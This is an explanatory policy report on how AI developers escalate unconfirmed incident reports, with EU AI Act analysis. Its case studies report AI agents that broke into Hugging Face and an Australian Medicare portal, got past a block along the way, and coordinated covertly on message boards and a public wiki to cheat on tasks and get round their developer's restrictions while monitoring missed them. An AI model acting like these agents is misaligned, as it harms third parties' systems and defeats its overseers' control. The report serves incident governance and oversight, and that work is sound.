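# Escalating unverified AI incident reports: from developer staff to leadership, boards and regulators

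## Unconfirmed reports and the people who handle them

An unconfirmed report is a claim that an incident has happened or may be happening, made by someone who has not yet established its facts, cause or source. At an AI company, the claim usually concerns a model that may, for example, have accessed a computer without permission or given a stranger real help with a weapon. A junior engineer may be the first to see a sign of this, but other people have the power to stop the model, warn someone outside the company or inform a regulator.

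Two laws already require companies to pass on some of these reports. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to report "critical safety incidents", and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". Much of the practice for handling reports comes from cybersecurity. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* adapts that practice to AI agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published these voluntary recommendations in October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

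### From a signal to a public statement

Suppose an engineer at such a company is checking logs on a Friday evening and finds a record of forty megabytes going from a test environment to an outside address. The environment was built as a sealed network in which a model practises breaking into dummy computers. The model may have found a way out, a colleague may have opened a connection to install software and forgotten to close it, or the logging tool may have mislabelled traffic that never left the building. The engineer cannot tell which, and the people who could help her have gone home.

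She has a signal. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standards institute's guide to handling computer attacks, would class it as an event, which is anything observable that involves computing equipment, even a user logging in. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident must actually or imminently endanger information or systems without lawful authority, or break or threaten to break a law or security policy. Her forty megabytes might turn out to be any of these.

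Signals also come from outside the organisation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets the California and EU rules, lists users, regulators and the press among its sources, along with employees and automated monitoring. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to take outside complaints seriously, such as a message from a stranger who says one of their machines is attacking him. In the invented case, that stranger would be whoever owns the address at the other end.

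Next, an incident team usually triages the report, sorting it quickly by urgency and credibility. Its members can phone the colleague, which takes minutes, or compare the log with the firewall's record, which may take an hour. Reading everything the model did that evening could take days. Nelson and colleagues tell the team to verify that an incident has occurred before estimating its severity and urgency. OpenAI describes the same order, in which its staff assess whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, then determine its severity and notify internal teams.

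If a team follows that order literally, a report that is probably false but would be very grave if true can stall at the first step before anyone considers the second. But the order can be read less literally. Nelson and colleagues say that teams should apply their criteria to "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so a team may declare an incident based on assumptions it has not finished checking.

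Escalation means passing the report to someone with more authority to act on it. (Nelson and colleagues call this "elevation" and use "escalation" for adding resources or time, so the word may mean something different in their guide than in a company's plan.) The people above the incident team are typically executives, sometimes advised by a group of safety specialists, and then a committee of the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. However, this arrangement governs safeguards for powerful models, and unconfirmed incident reports may not follow the same route. OpenAI's incident procedure mentions only "appropriate internal teams"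 and doesn't specify when directors are told of a particular report. Other developers may do this differently.

A determination is a formal finding, by a person entitled to make it, that an event is or is not an incident of a given class. One event can need several determinations because the classes differ. OpenAI first applies definitions it wrote for operational use, then separately analyses whether the law requires a report.

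For AI agents, the finding can depend heavily on the cause, which an unconfirmed report has not established. NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an outsider planted text that directed the model to send the data (prompt injection), they count the action as instructed and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the colleague left a connection open by mistake and the model used it without being instructed to, the event can still qualify, since their examples include exploiting a human error. Two of the engineer's three explanations may therefore both be true, and confirming the colleague's mistake would not rule out misbehavior by the model.

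Notification means telling an affected party or a public authority. Nelson and colleagues propose that designated people, rather than the engineer, contact regulators and law enforcement, following criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. The October practices include separate practices for notifying affected parties, government and the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also ask companies to voluntarily share SI-specific details of control incidents and near misses with them, in addition to any legally required reporting.

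Public disclosure is separate from a private warning and has a different audience. A company can warn the owner of the address on Friday night and publish nothing for weeks, or ever. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that when OpenAI made six incidents public in September 2026, it was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues.

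In most companies these stages will overlap, and a journalist's phone call can trigger the last one first. Responsibilities are also unsettled where one company trains the model and another runs it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering splitting its guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Workshop participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a problem for any procedure that requires a person to act at every stage.

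### Two thresholds

A report must meet two thresholds before anyone passes it on. The evidence threshold is how sure a person must be that the event occurred. The severity threshold is how much actual or possible harm the event must involve.

A report can meet the threshold for evidence but not for severity. Suppose the firewall's record, the model's transcript and the colleague's account all show that the model fetched a public software package from a site not on its approved list. The model sent out no private data, and nothing else happened. The team is as certain as it will ever be, but it probably has no reason to wake an executive.

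Suppose instead that the forty megabytes appear in only one log, which lists a hospital's network as their destination, and that the logging tool has produced phantom entries before. An intrusion into a hospital would meet almost any severity threshold, but it is not yet known whether one occurred, and on the evidence so far it may be more likely that none did. Cases like this account for most of the difficulty in handling unconfirmed reports.

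A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is easy to confuse with an unconfirmed report. Yet the facts of a near miss may be fully known, for example that the model reached the hospital's login page, tried two passwords and stopped. The doubt is about how to count harm that did not happen. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They found that mandatory schemes generally cover severe harm that has occurred, while near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. Mandatory schemes can therefore leave out a great deal. In one hospital study that they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody has shown whether AI incidents follow similar proportions.

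Lowering a threshold can also cause problems. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems can fill with material of doubtful use, and many false alarms could hide a real one. The remedy depends on which threshold let the reports through. If staff are passing on trivial events, a clearer list of what counts as harm will help. It won't help the engineer, who already knows that breaking into a hospital is serious.

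### Information, determination and decision

An executive might receive three statements that Friday night. "The log shows forty megabytes leaving the test environment at 21:10" is information, which anyone may supply. "This was an SI control incident" is a determination, which counts only if it comes from the person whose job it is to make it. "Suspend the run" is an authorised decision if the speaker has been given the power to order it. An authorised decision is a choice to contain, pause, notify or publish.

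Staff can decide how to respond before anyone has determined what happened. An engineer with authority to cut a network connection can do so while the cause is still unknown. This has drawbacks, since Nelson and colleagues point out that a quick return to normal can conflict with watching the intruder or investigating thoroughly. Determining what happened can also leave the next step undecided. A finding that the event was a control incident may create a legal duty to notify someone, but the company still has to decide whether to halt its other training runs.

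Nelson and colleagues want the response policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. They would let incident handlers choose containment measures, while an organisation's leadership may keep the decision to shut down critical services. For AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA go further and recommend automatically enforcing responses the company has chosen in advance. Someone with authority decides how to respond to a class of events weeks before one occurs, and software carries out the decision.

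Restarting takes more authority than stopping. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that under the October practices, a training run, evaluation or deployment should start or resume only when leadership is satisfied. This seems sensible, because a mistaken restart could put the model back on somebody else's network, which is worse than the computing time usually lost to a mistaken stop.

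Trouble begins when someone reading a forwarded message mistakes a possible action for an approved one. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, an engineer writes that the company may have to warn a hospital. Her manager forwards the note with the subject line "hospital notification", and a third person, reading it on a phone, concludes that someone has approved a warning, although nobody has decided anything.

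### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people tend to confuse.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and it depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority after a defined kind of event, generally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing an ongoing incident. The engineer's company is sharing information if it tells other developers about a flaw that lets models out of this type of test environment. It is reporting when it files a notice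 with a state office, and responding when it cuts the connection.

The Forum argues that confusing them does harm. If a frank conversation between companies can trigger a legal duty to report, the companies will tell each other less. If a deadline implicitly requires a finished root-cause analysis, the reports will be unreliable or the burden on those who file them will be unrealistic. A government office that receives reports may also have nobody able to act on them. These points are reasonable, but they come from the companies that would have to file the reports, which have an interest in narrow duties and generous deadlines.

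The brief is weaker on which events must be reported. The Forum says that not every "anomaly, near-miss, false positive or concerning signal" will qualify, and suggests voluntary channels for lower-risk incidents and early signs. But the list mixes events that may be too minor to report with reports that are wrong or unconfirmed. A near miss may fall below the severity threshold, whereas a false positive is an event that did not occur as reported, and a concerning signal is one that nobody has yet checked and that could be the start of a severe incident.

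The engineer's first message does not fit any of the three activities well. She is writing to her manager, so it is not a report to an authority and hardly an exchange between organisations. Nor is it response, which the Forum defines as starting once somebody has identified an incident. The definitions do not cover the hours before that, when people at a company suspect an incident and have to decide who should know.

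### Four positions

People who have thought about those hours disagree about what should happen in them.

- **Report on suspicion:** the company should pass a serious report to the people who may need to act while its truth is still open, say plainly that it is unconfirmed, and correct it later.
- **Confirm first:** the company should establish that an incident happened, and roughly what it was, before it tells anyone outside.
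- **Let the developer sort the reports:** the developer's specialists and board should decide which reports go further, because they have the logs and understand the systems.
- **Give staff a channel outside management:** employees should be able to take a report to someone whom management does not control, so that no manager can stop it.

Governments also differ on when they want to be told. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October 2026 that some want a deep analysis before they hear from the company and others want to know at once, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A company might well combine the positions in part by confirming minor reports before passing them on and passing grave ones on at once. The positions differ on how likely an incident must be before someone passes the report on, and on how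 to keep unverified information from being mistaken for an authorised decision.

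## How long warnings took to travel in five cases from 2026

Five incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long warnings take to travel. In each, AI models in training or testing took unauthorised actions on computer systems. Three involve OpenAI's models, one involves Anthropic's, and one involves Google's Gemini models. Most of the dates of internal events come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have checked few of them.

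### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a chronology that begins in April, so it covers what staff noticed both before and after the break-in.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, which OpenAI had not intended. The team also saw internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. OpenAI does not say when the team told anyone senior. On 26 May other agents wrote files to Hugging Face itself, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode with the one in July.

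The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using an internal software server to post messages to each other and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

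A week later the same server failed under the load. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that point, but its on-call responders had identified a message board eight days before the incident opened.

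Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. By the time it published a notice on 16 July, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

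The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders started shutting down ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They still had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

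Much of the evidence connecting the two investigations came from the affected party, and OpenAI got it by making contact before it was sure. It is less clear when OpenAI's executives heard, because the technical report describes teams reporting regularly to executive leadership during the response but doesn't date the first report. OpenAI (2026) adds, in a notice posted on 21 July and later updated, that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, but doesn't say when the committee first learned of the matter.

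In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They studied how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's handling of the investigation and the earlier episodes in training were out of scope, and they did not see the company's technical report before publication, so their report can't be used to check who at OpenAI knew what in May and June. It does give a sense of how much evidence was in OpenAI's own systems. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board in roughly five days, and by the afternoon of 11 July some 700 of them were taking part in the attack.

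### The posts on a German wiki

Other OpenAI agents left each other public notes on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, sharing ways to cheat on their tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

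Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, drew up a timeline from a report by the researchers who found the posts. Agents began posting on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The site's staff had a warning within nine days, but they may not have known what the posts were, although about half the agents had signed with names like "OpenAIResearcher".

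Nobody outside OpenAI has established when the company found out. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, someone at OpenAI knew something was wrong 74 days before the story came out, and before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. But agents can stop together for other reasons. Wijk and colleagues saw many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack cut off early on 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to those agents, and could not explain it.

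Reuters first reported the incident on Friday 4 September, and NDTV reprinted the report as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. "Officials" could mean the chief executive or a head of department. Four people also said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to investigate this kind of activity more widely, but that others there, including legal advisers, had resisted.

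OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". The spokesperson added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The reply addresses the lawyers' conduct but not when officials learned of the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports a stronger version of the allegation, that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet, and attributes it to unnamed employees. That claim is absent from the Reuters text that NDTV reprinted, so it probably deserves less weight than the claim that officials had known for weeks.

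OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on 5 September. It called the episode misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to do what people intended, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The company did not immediately answer when Reuters asked why it had waited, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September.

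On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to Nolan. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Helmut Leitner, the retired software developer who hosts DseWiki on the server the agents had used, told Reuters in an article carried by Euronext the week after the story broke that OpenAI had not contacted him.

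The public learned about the case from people outside the company. Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two researchers found the posts by searching the open web. They found them in late August, about two months after the last edit.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its requests, and the agent found a way into files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said there was no evidence the agent had accessed anyone's personal information.

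OpenAI found the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing because of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports this from the company's statement to Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* also gives mid-August, but one passage puts the discovery in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

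Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the government's cybersecurity, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The minister for the public service learned of the breach in the week before the public announcement, and the prime minister's office learned of it over the weekend of 19 and 20 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company took "way too long", according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026).

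The email's wording may have delayed the warning further. It opened by "notifying you of a security vulnerability identified during our review" of model activity, and recommended that the team responsible look into it. Government agencies get similar messages from independent security researchers, and TechRadar says a public inbox is a normal place to send them. OpenAI did explain that one of its own models had found and used the flaw, but someone skimming the inbox could still have taken the email for a routine bug report rather than a company's admission that its model had entered a government system.

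Bot Mutiny summarises OpenAI's statement to Australia, in which the company says it meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, and concedes that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The agency got five paragraphs and an offer of a briefing, with supporting evidence "as available". OpenAI's later apology named other Australian systems that its models had touched, including a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI then added a service that records the history of fires in national parks. The company seems to have waited nearly four weeks for a complete account, and its account was still incomplete when it wrote to the agency.

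### Anthropic's past tests and the Gemini test

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. It found the breaches by reviewing past test runs. Gemini models committed breaches during a test in May, and confirmation came in September, after journalists asked.

### The dates side by side

The table gives dates in 2026. A dash makes no claim about whether a date is public.

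| Case | Event | First internal signal | Reached someone with authority | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Late May, 27 June and 5 July for earlier activity; 19 July for the alert that led to the break-in | Incident-response leaders by 5–6 July, unaware of the message board; date for executives not in OpenAI's report | 20 July | Police told by Hugging Face by 16 July; no date for OpenAI in its account of the response | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
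| German wiki | 24 May–2 July | Not public as of 7 September | "Weeks" before 4 September, according to Reuters' unnamed sources; exact date not public as of 7 September | Moderator noticed on 2 June; host had not heard from OpenAI a week after the story | European Commission by 7 September; exact date not public | 4 September by researchers and Reuters; 5 September by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | – | 10 September, by email to a public inbox | 10 September (the affected party was a government agency) | 23 September by the prime minister |
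| Anthropic's three breaches | Past test runs | Found in a later review | – | – | – | 30 July |
| Gemini breaches | May | – | – | – | – | September, after press questions |

Hugging Face waited nine days from the start of the break-in to learn whose agents had attacked it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a slightly longer estimate from the Wall Street Journal. Services Australia waited 84 days. The wiki's host had still not heard from OpenAI more than a hundred days after the first post. The public waited 97 days to learn of the Medicare case and 103 days to learn of the wiki case. For Gemini, the wait was between three and five months, depending on the exact dates in May and September.

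### Where the time went

These totals include several kinds of delay. For much of the time, nobody at the company had seen the signal. This was true for roughly 58 of the 84 days in the Medicare case, if "mid-August" means about the 15th, and for the eight days between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and the alert of 19 July. It also seems to be true of Anthropic's breaches, which a review of old tests uncovered. A rule about when to escalate would not have shortened these periods, because there was no report to pass on, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the agents in the test were running without them.

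In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, people did see something, but they treated it as part of the research. Agents in a test like ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert that they are doing so can look like a sign that the test is working. This is probably why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in and 23 days before Hugging Face learned who was responsible. Their decision is easy to criticize in hindsight, because all five of these cases turned out to be real and nobody has published how many similar alerts at OpenAI came to nothing.

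On 5 July the responders took the matter more seriously. They understood that a server had been compromised, and they repaired it and told its maker within a day. But they handled the incident as a software fault, and the leaders in charge did not learn about the message board, even though other staff already knew about it. The report those leaders received was accurate but left out what turned out to matter most, that agents had been working together. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is less clear whether a longer pause would have prevented the break-in, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs and used a different flaw.

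OpenAI may have classed the wiki posts in a similar way. Its public statement compared them with examples of misalignment it had already disclosed, as a laboratory would when describing a finding about its models. To Leitner, somebody's software had taken over a website he hosted. A company that sees such an event only as a research result has no obvious reason to call the website's owner.

Waiting to finish an investigation clearly explains only one of the delays, the roughly 26 days between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare access and its email. OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day of the 19 July alert, on evidence it described as showing a likely connection. It may have acted faster then because Hugging Face was already dealing with a known attack and OpenAI had found credentials that might still work, while the Medicare access was two months old and seemed to be over. But the flaw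 in the portal may have stayed open to anyone else who found it, and the agency could not look for it until somebody told it.

This explanation doesn't fit the wiki case well. If Reuters' sources are right, officials kept quiet because executives were busy with a bigger incident, and some insiders wanted more investigation but did not get it. OpenAI disputes part of this and has not offered a reason of its own. Perhaps nobody had the job of deciding whether to tell the site's owner.

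In Australia, there was also a delay after OpenAI sent its warning. The prime minister's announcement came thirteen days after the email, and his office did not know about the incident for the first nine or ten of those days. The agency caused some of this delay by taking four days after reading the email to bring in the Signals Directorate and eleven to ask OpenAI for details. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by phoning the directorate directly, or by saying in the email's first line that its model had broken into a government server.

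## The case for reporting on suspicion

In the Medicare case, people who favour reporting on suspicion would say OpenAI should have sent Services Australia a shorter message in August, before it finished investigating. OpenAI could have named the portal and said that a model had probably reached non-public files, but that it did not yet know how many. The agency could then have looked for the security hole while OpenAI kept reading its logs.

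One argument for reporting on suspicion is that there may be very little time to intervene. About 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of the first day. The owner of a stolen password can replace it in minutes, but only after learning of the theft. Evidence can also be lost before a warning arrives. If a hospital keeps network records for thirty days and is warned thirty-five days after an incident, it will already have deleted the records from that night.

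A developer may also be unable to confirm the report on its own. Gomez, Harré and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They argue that for most kinds of AI incident, the developer sees nearly all the early signs and has the least incentive to report them, while the people who could assess the harm cannot see what set it off. In the invented case of the engineer with the forty megabytes, her logs show data leaving her company, and the hospital's logs would show whether anything arrived. Her company may therefore never be able to call the hospital if it must first confirm an intrusion.

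This is probably the best part of the case, and the Hugging Face investigation supports it, since the victim had already found the name of OpenAI's server. The argument is weaker when the doubt is about the company's own equipment. A colleague can check in ten minutes whether the test environment had an internet connection at all, and the hospital cannot help with that.

Another argument for reporting on suspicion is that a company can withdraw a mistaken report but cannot undo the delay of a late one. This is true of a private message to a security team. It is less true if a hospital has responded to the report by disconnecting its network and cancelling a day's appointments, or if someone has passed the message to a newspaper. The argument therefore works best when the first report goes to a few people who can take precautions that are easy to reverse.

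### The European Union's deadlines

The EU's rules partly reflect this position. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate, but the article sets no deadline in days.

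The numbers come from Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

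Except in "exceptional circumstances", signatories must send a first report within these limits:

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) |
| 10 days | A person's death |
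| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights |

The deadline for reporting a death is ten days, compared with five for a breach, so the order of the deadlines probably reflects how quickly each kind of harm can spread more than how grave it is.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The company must report if it establishes a causal link between the model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". Each deadline is tied to a disruption, a breach, a death or some other harm, so the Code seems to allow for doubt about whether the model caused the harm but not about whether the harm occurred. If a company doesn't know whether a breach took place, the reporting period has probably not started.

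On Friday night, the engineer has one log entry and no known breach, so her company probably doesn't have to report to the AI Office yet. Suppose that on Saturday the hospital reports an intrusion, and the model's transcript shows that it connected to the hospital's network. The company now knows that its model was involved, so it has until Thursday to report, even though a human intruder may have done the damage on the same night.

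The Code's glossary does not define awareness, so it is unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. In early July, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, while the leaders handling the incident did not. If a company becomes aware only when its lawyers or executives do, slow internal escalation also postpones the legal deadline. A regulator would presumably oppose that reading, but the wording does not rule it out.

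The first report must cover seven things to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- what material the company has on the model's involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- anything it recommends that the authorities do

If the company lacks some of this information, it notes the gap in the report. It can provide a root-cause analysis later, along with any related patterns from monitoring the model after release, such as data on near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about root-cause analyses therefore does not apply to the first report under the Code.

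While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A complete final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the European Commission's text, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The text sets no time limit for these measures. Signatories also recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to send an early report that may be mistaken.

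The Commission has published a template for these reports. Act legal says one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official may not see at once how much the company has checked.

OpenAI would probably have met the five-day limit in the Hugging Face case. It concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, which would have made the deadline 25 July, and it told the public on 21 July. Foo (2026), in Reuters, quotes Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public. That may have been a briefing rather than a formal report with all seven items. The Medicare case happened outside the EU, but a five-day limit counted from about 15 August would have required a first report by about 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email.

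Under the Code, however, that report would not have gone to Services Australia. Commitment 9 directs reports to the AI Office and national authorities, and it doesn't require the company to warn the organisation whose systems the model entered. The authority might pass on a warning, and the company can recommend that it do so, but a hospital whose systems had been entered could lose several more days waiting for it.

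The five-day category also raises a legal question. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on that list, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. A company might therefore argue that a breach such as a stolen password is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms, which may happen weeks after the theft.

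Article 73 of the Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within fifteen days of becoming aware of the incident. Under the Code, the days run from when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. For a death, Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a causal relationship, with a limit of ten days. It also allows the first report to be incomplete.

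The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 for consultation in September 2025. It is unclear whether a final version has followed, so companies should not rely heavily on the draft's wording. They may have time to wait. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the main obligations for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

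### Whether the rules cover testing

All five of the 2026 cases happened while companies were training or testing models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those stages. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the critics' reading, which combines three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. If the duties in Article 55 apply only to providers and models that meet these definitions, a developer has no duty to report what an unreleased model does.

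Punto Informatico reports a different answer from a Commission official. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but said that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* attributes the same view to the official and notes that the Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A model loose on the internet is arguably in real-world conditions, although the phrase more naturally describes a planned trial.

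The official's answer is sensible policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale. It is less clearly supported by the definitions, which depend on what the developer has done with the model rather than on what the model has done to others. It also makes early reporting harder. A developer cannot know that it has a duty to report until it knows that its model escaped and affected the EU market, and those facts may be the ones in doubt. The rule would then accept suspicion about the cause but require something close to confirmation of the escape.

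The Code gives the Commission some support, because its opening recital refers to measures throughout a model's life, including development before release, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A company that has signed the Code would struggle to argue that it never expected to report an incident from testing. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a company that hasn't signed could ignore it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act itself may cover models that a company never releases.

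Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case show that whether an incident is reportable could depend largely on chance. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more powerful, unreleased model. If the duty to report depends on whether a model is on the market, an attack involving a released model may be reportable, while the same attack by an unreleased model alone may not be. The second attack is arguably more important to report, because nobody outside the company has had a chance to study that model.

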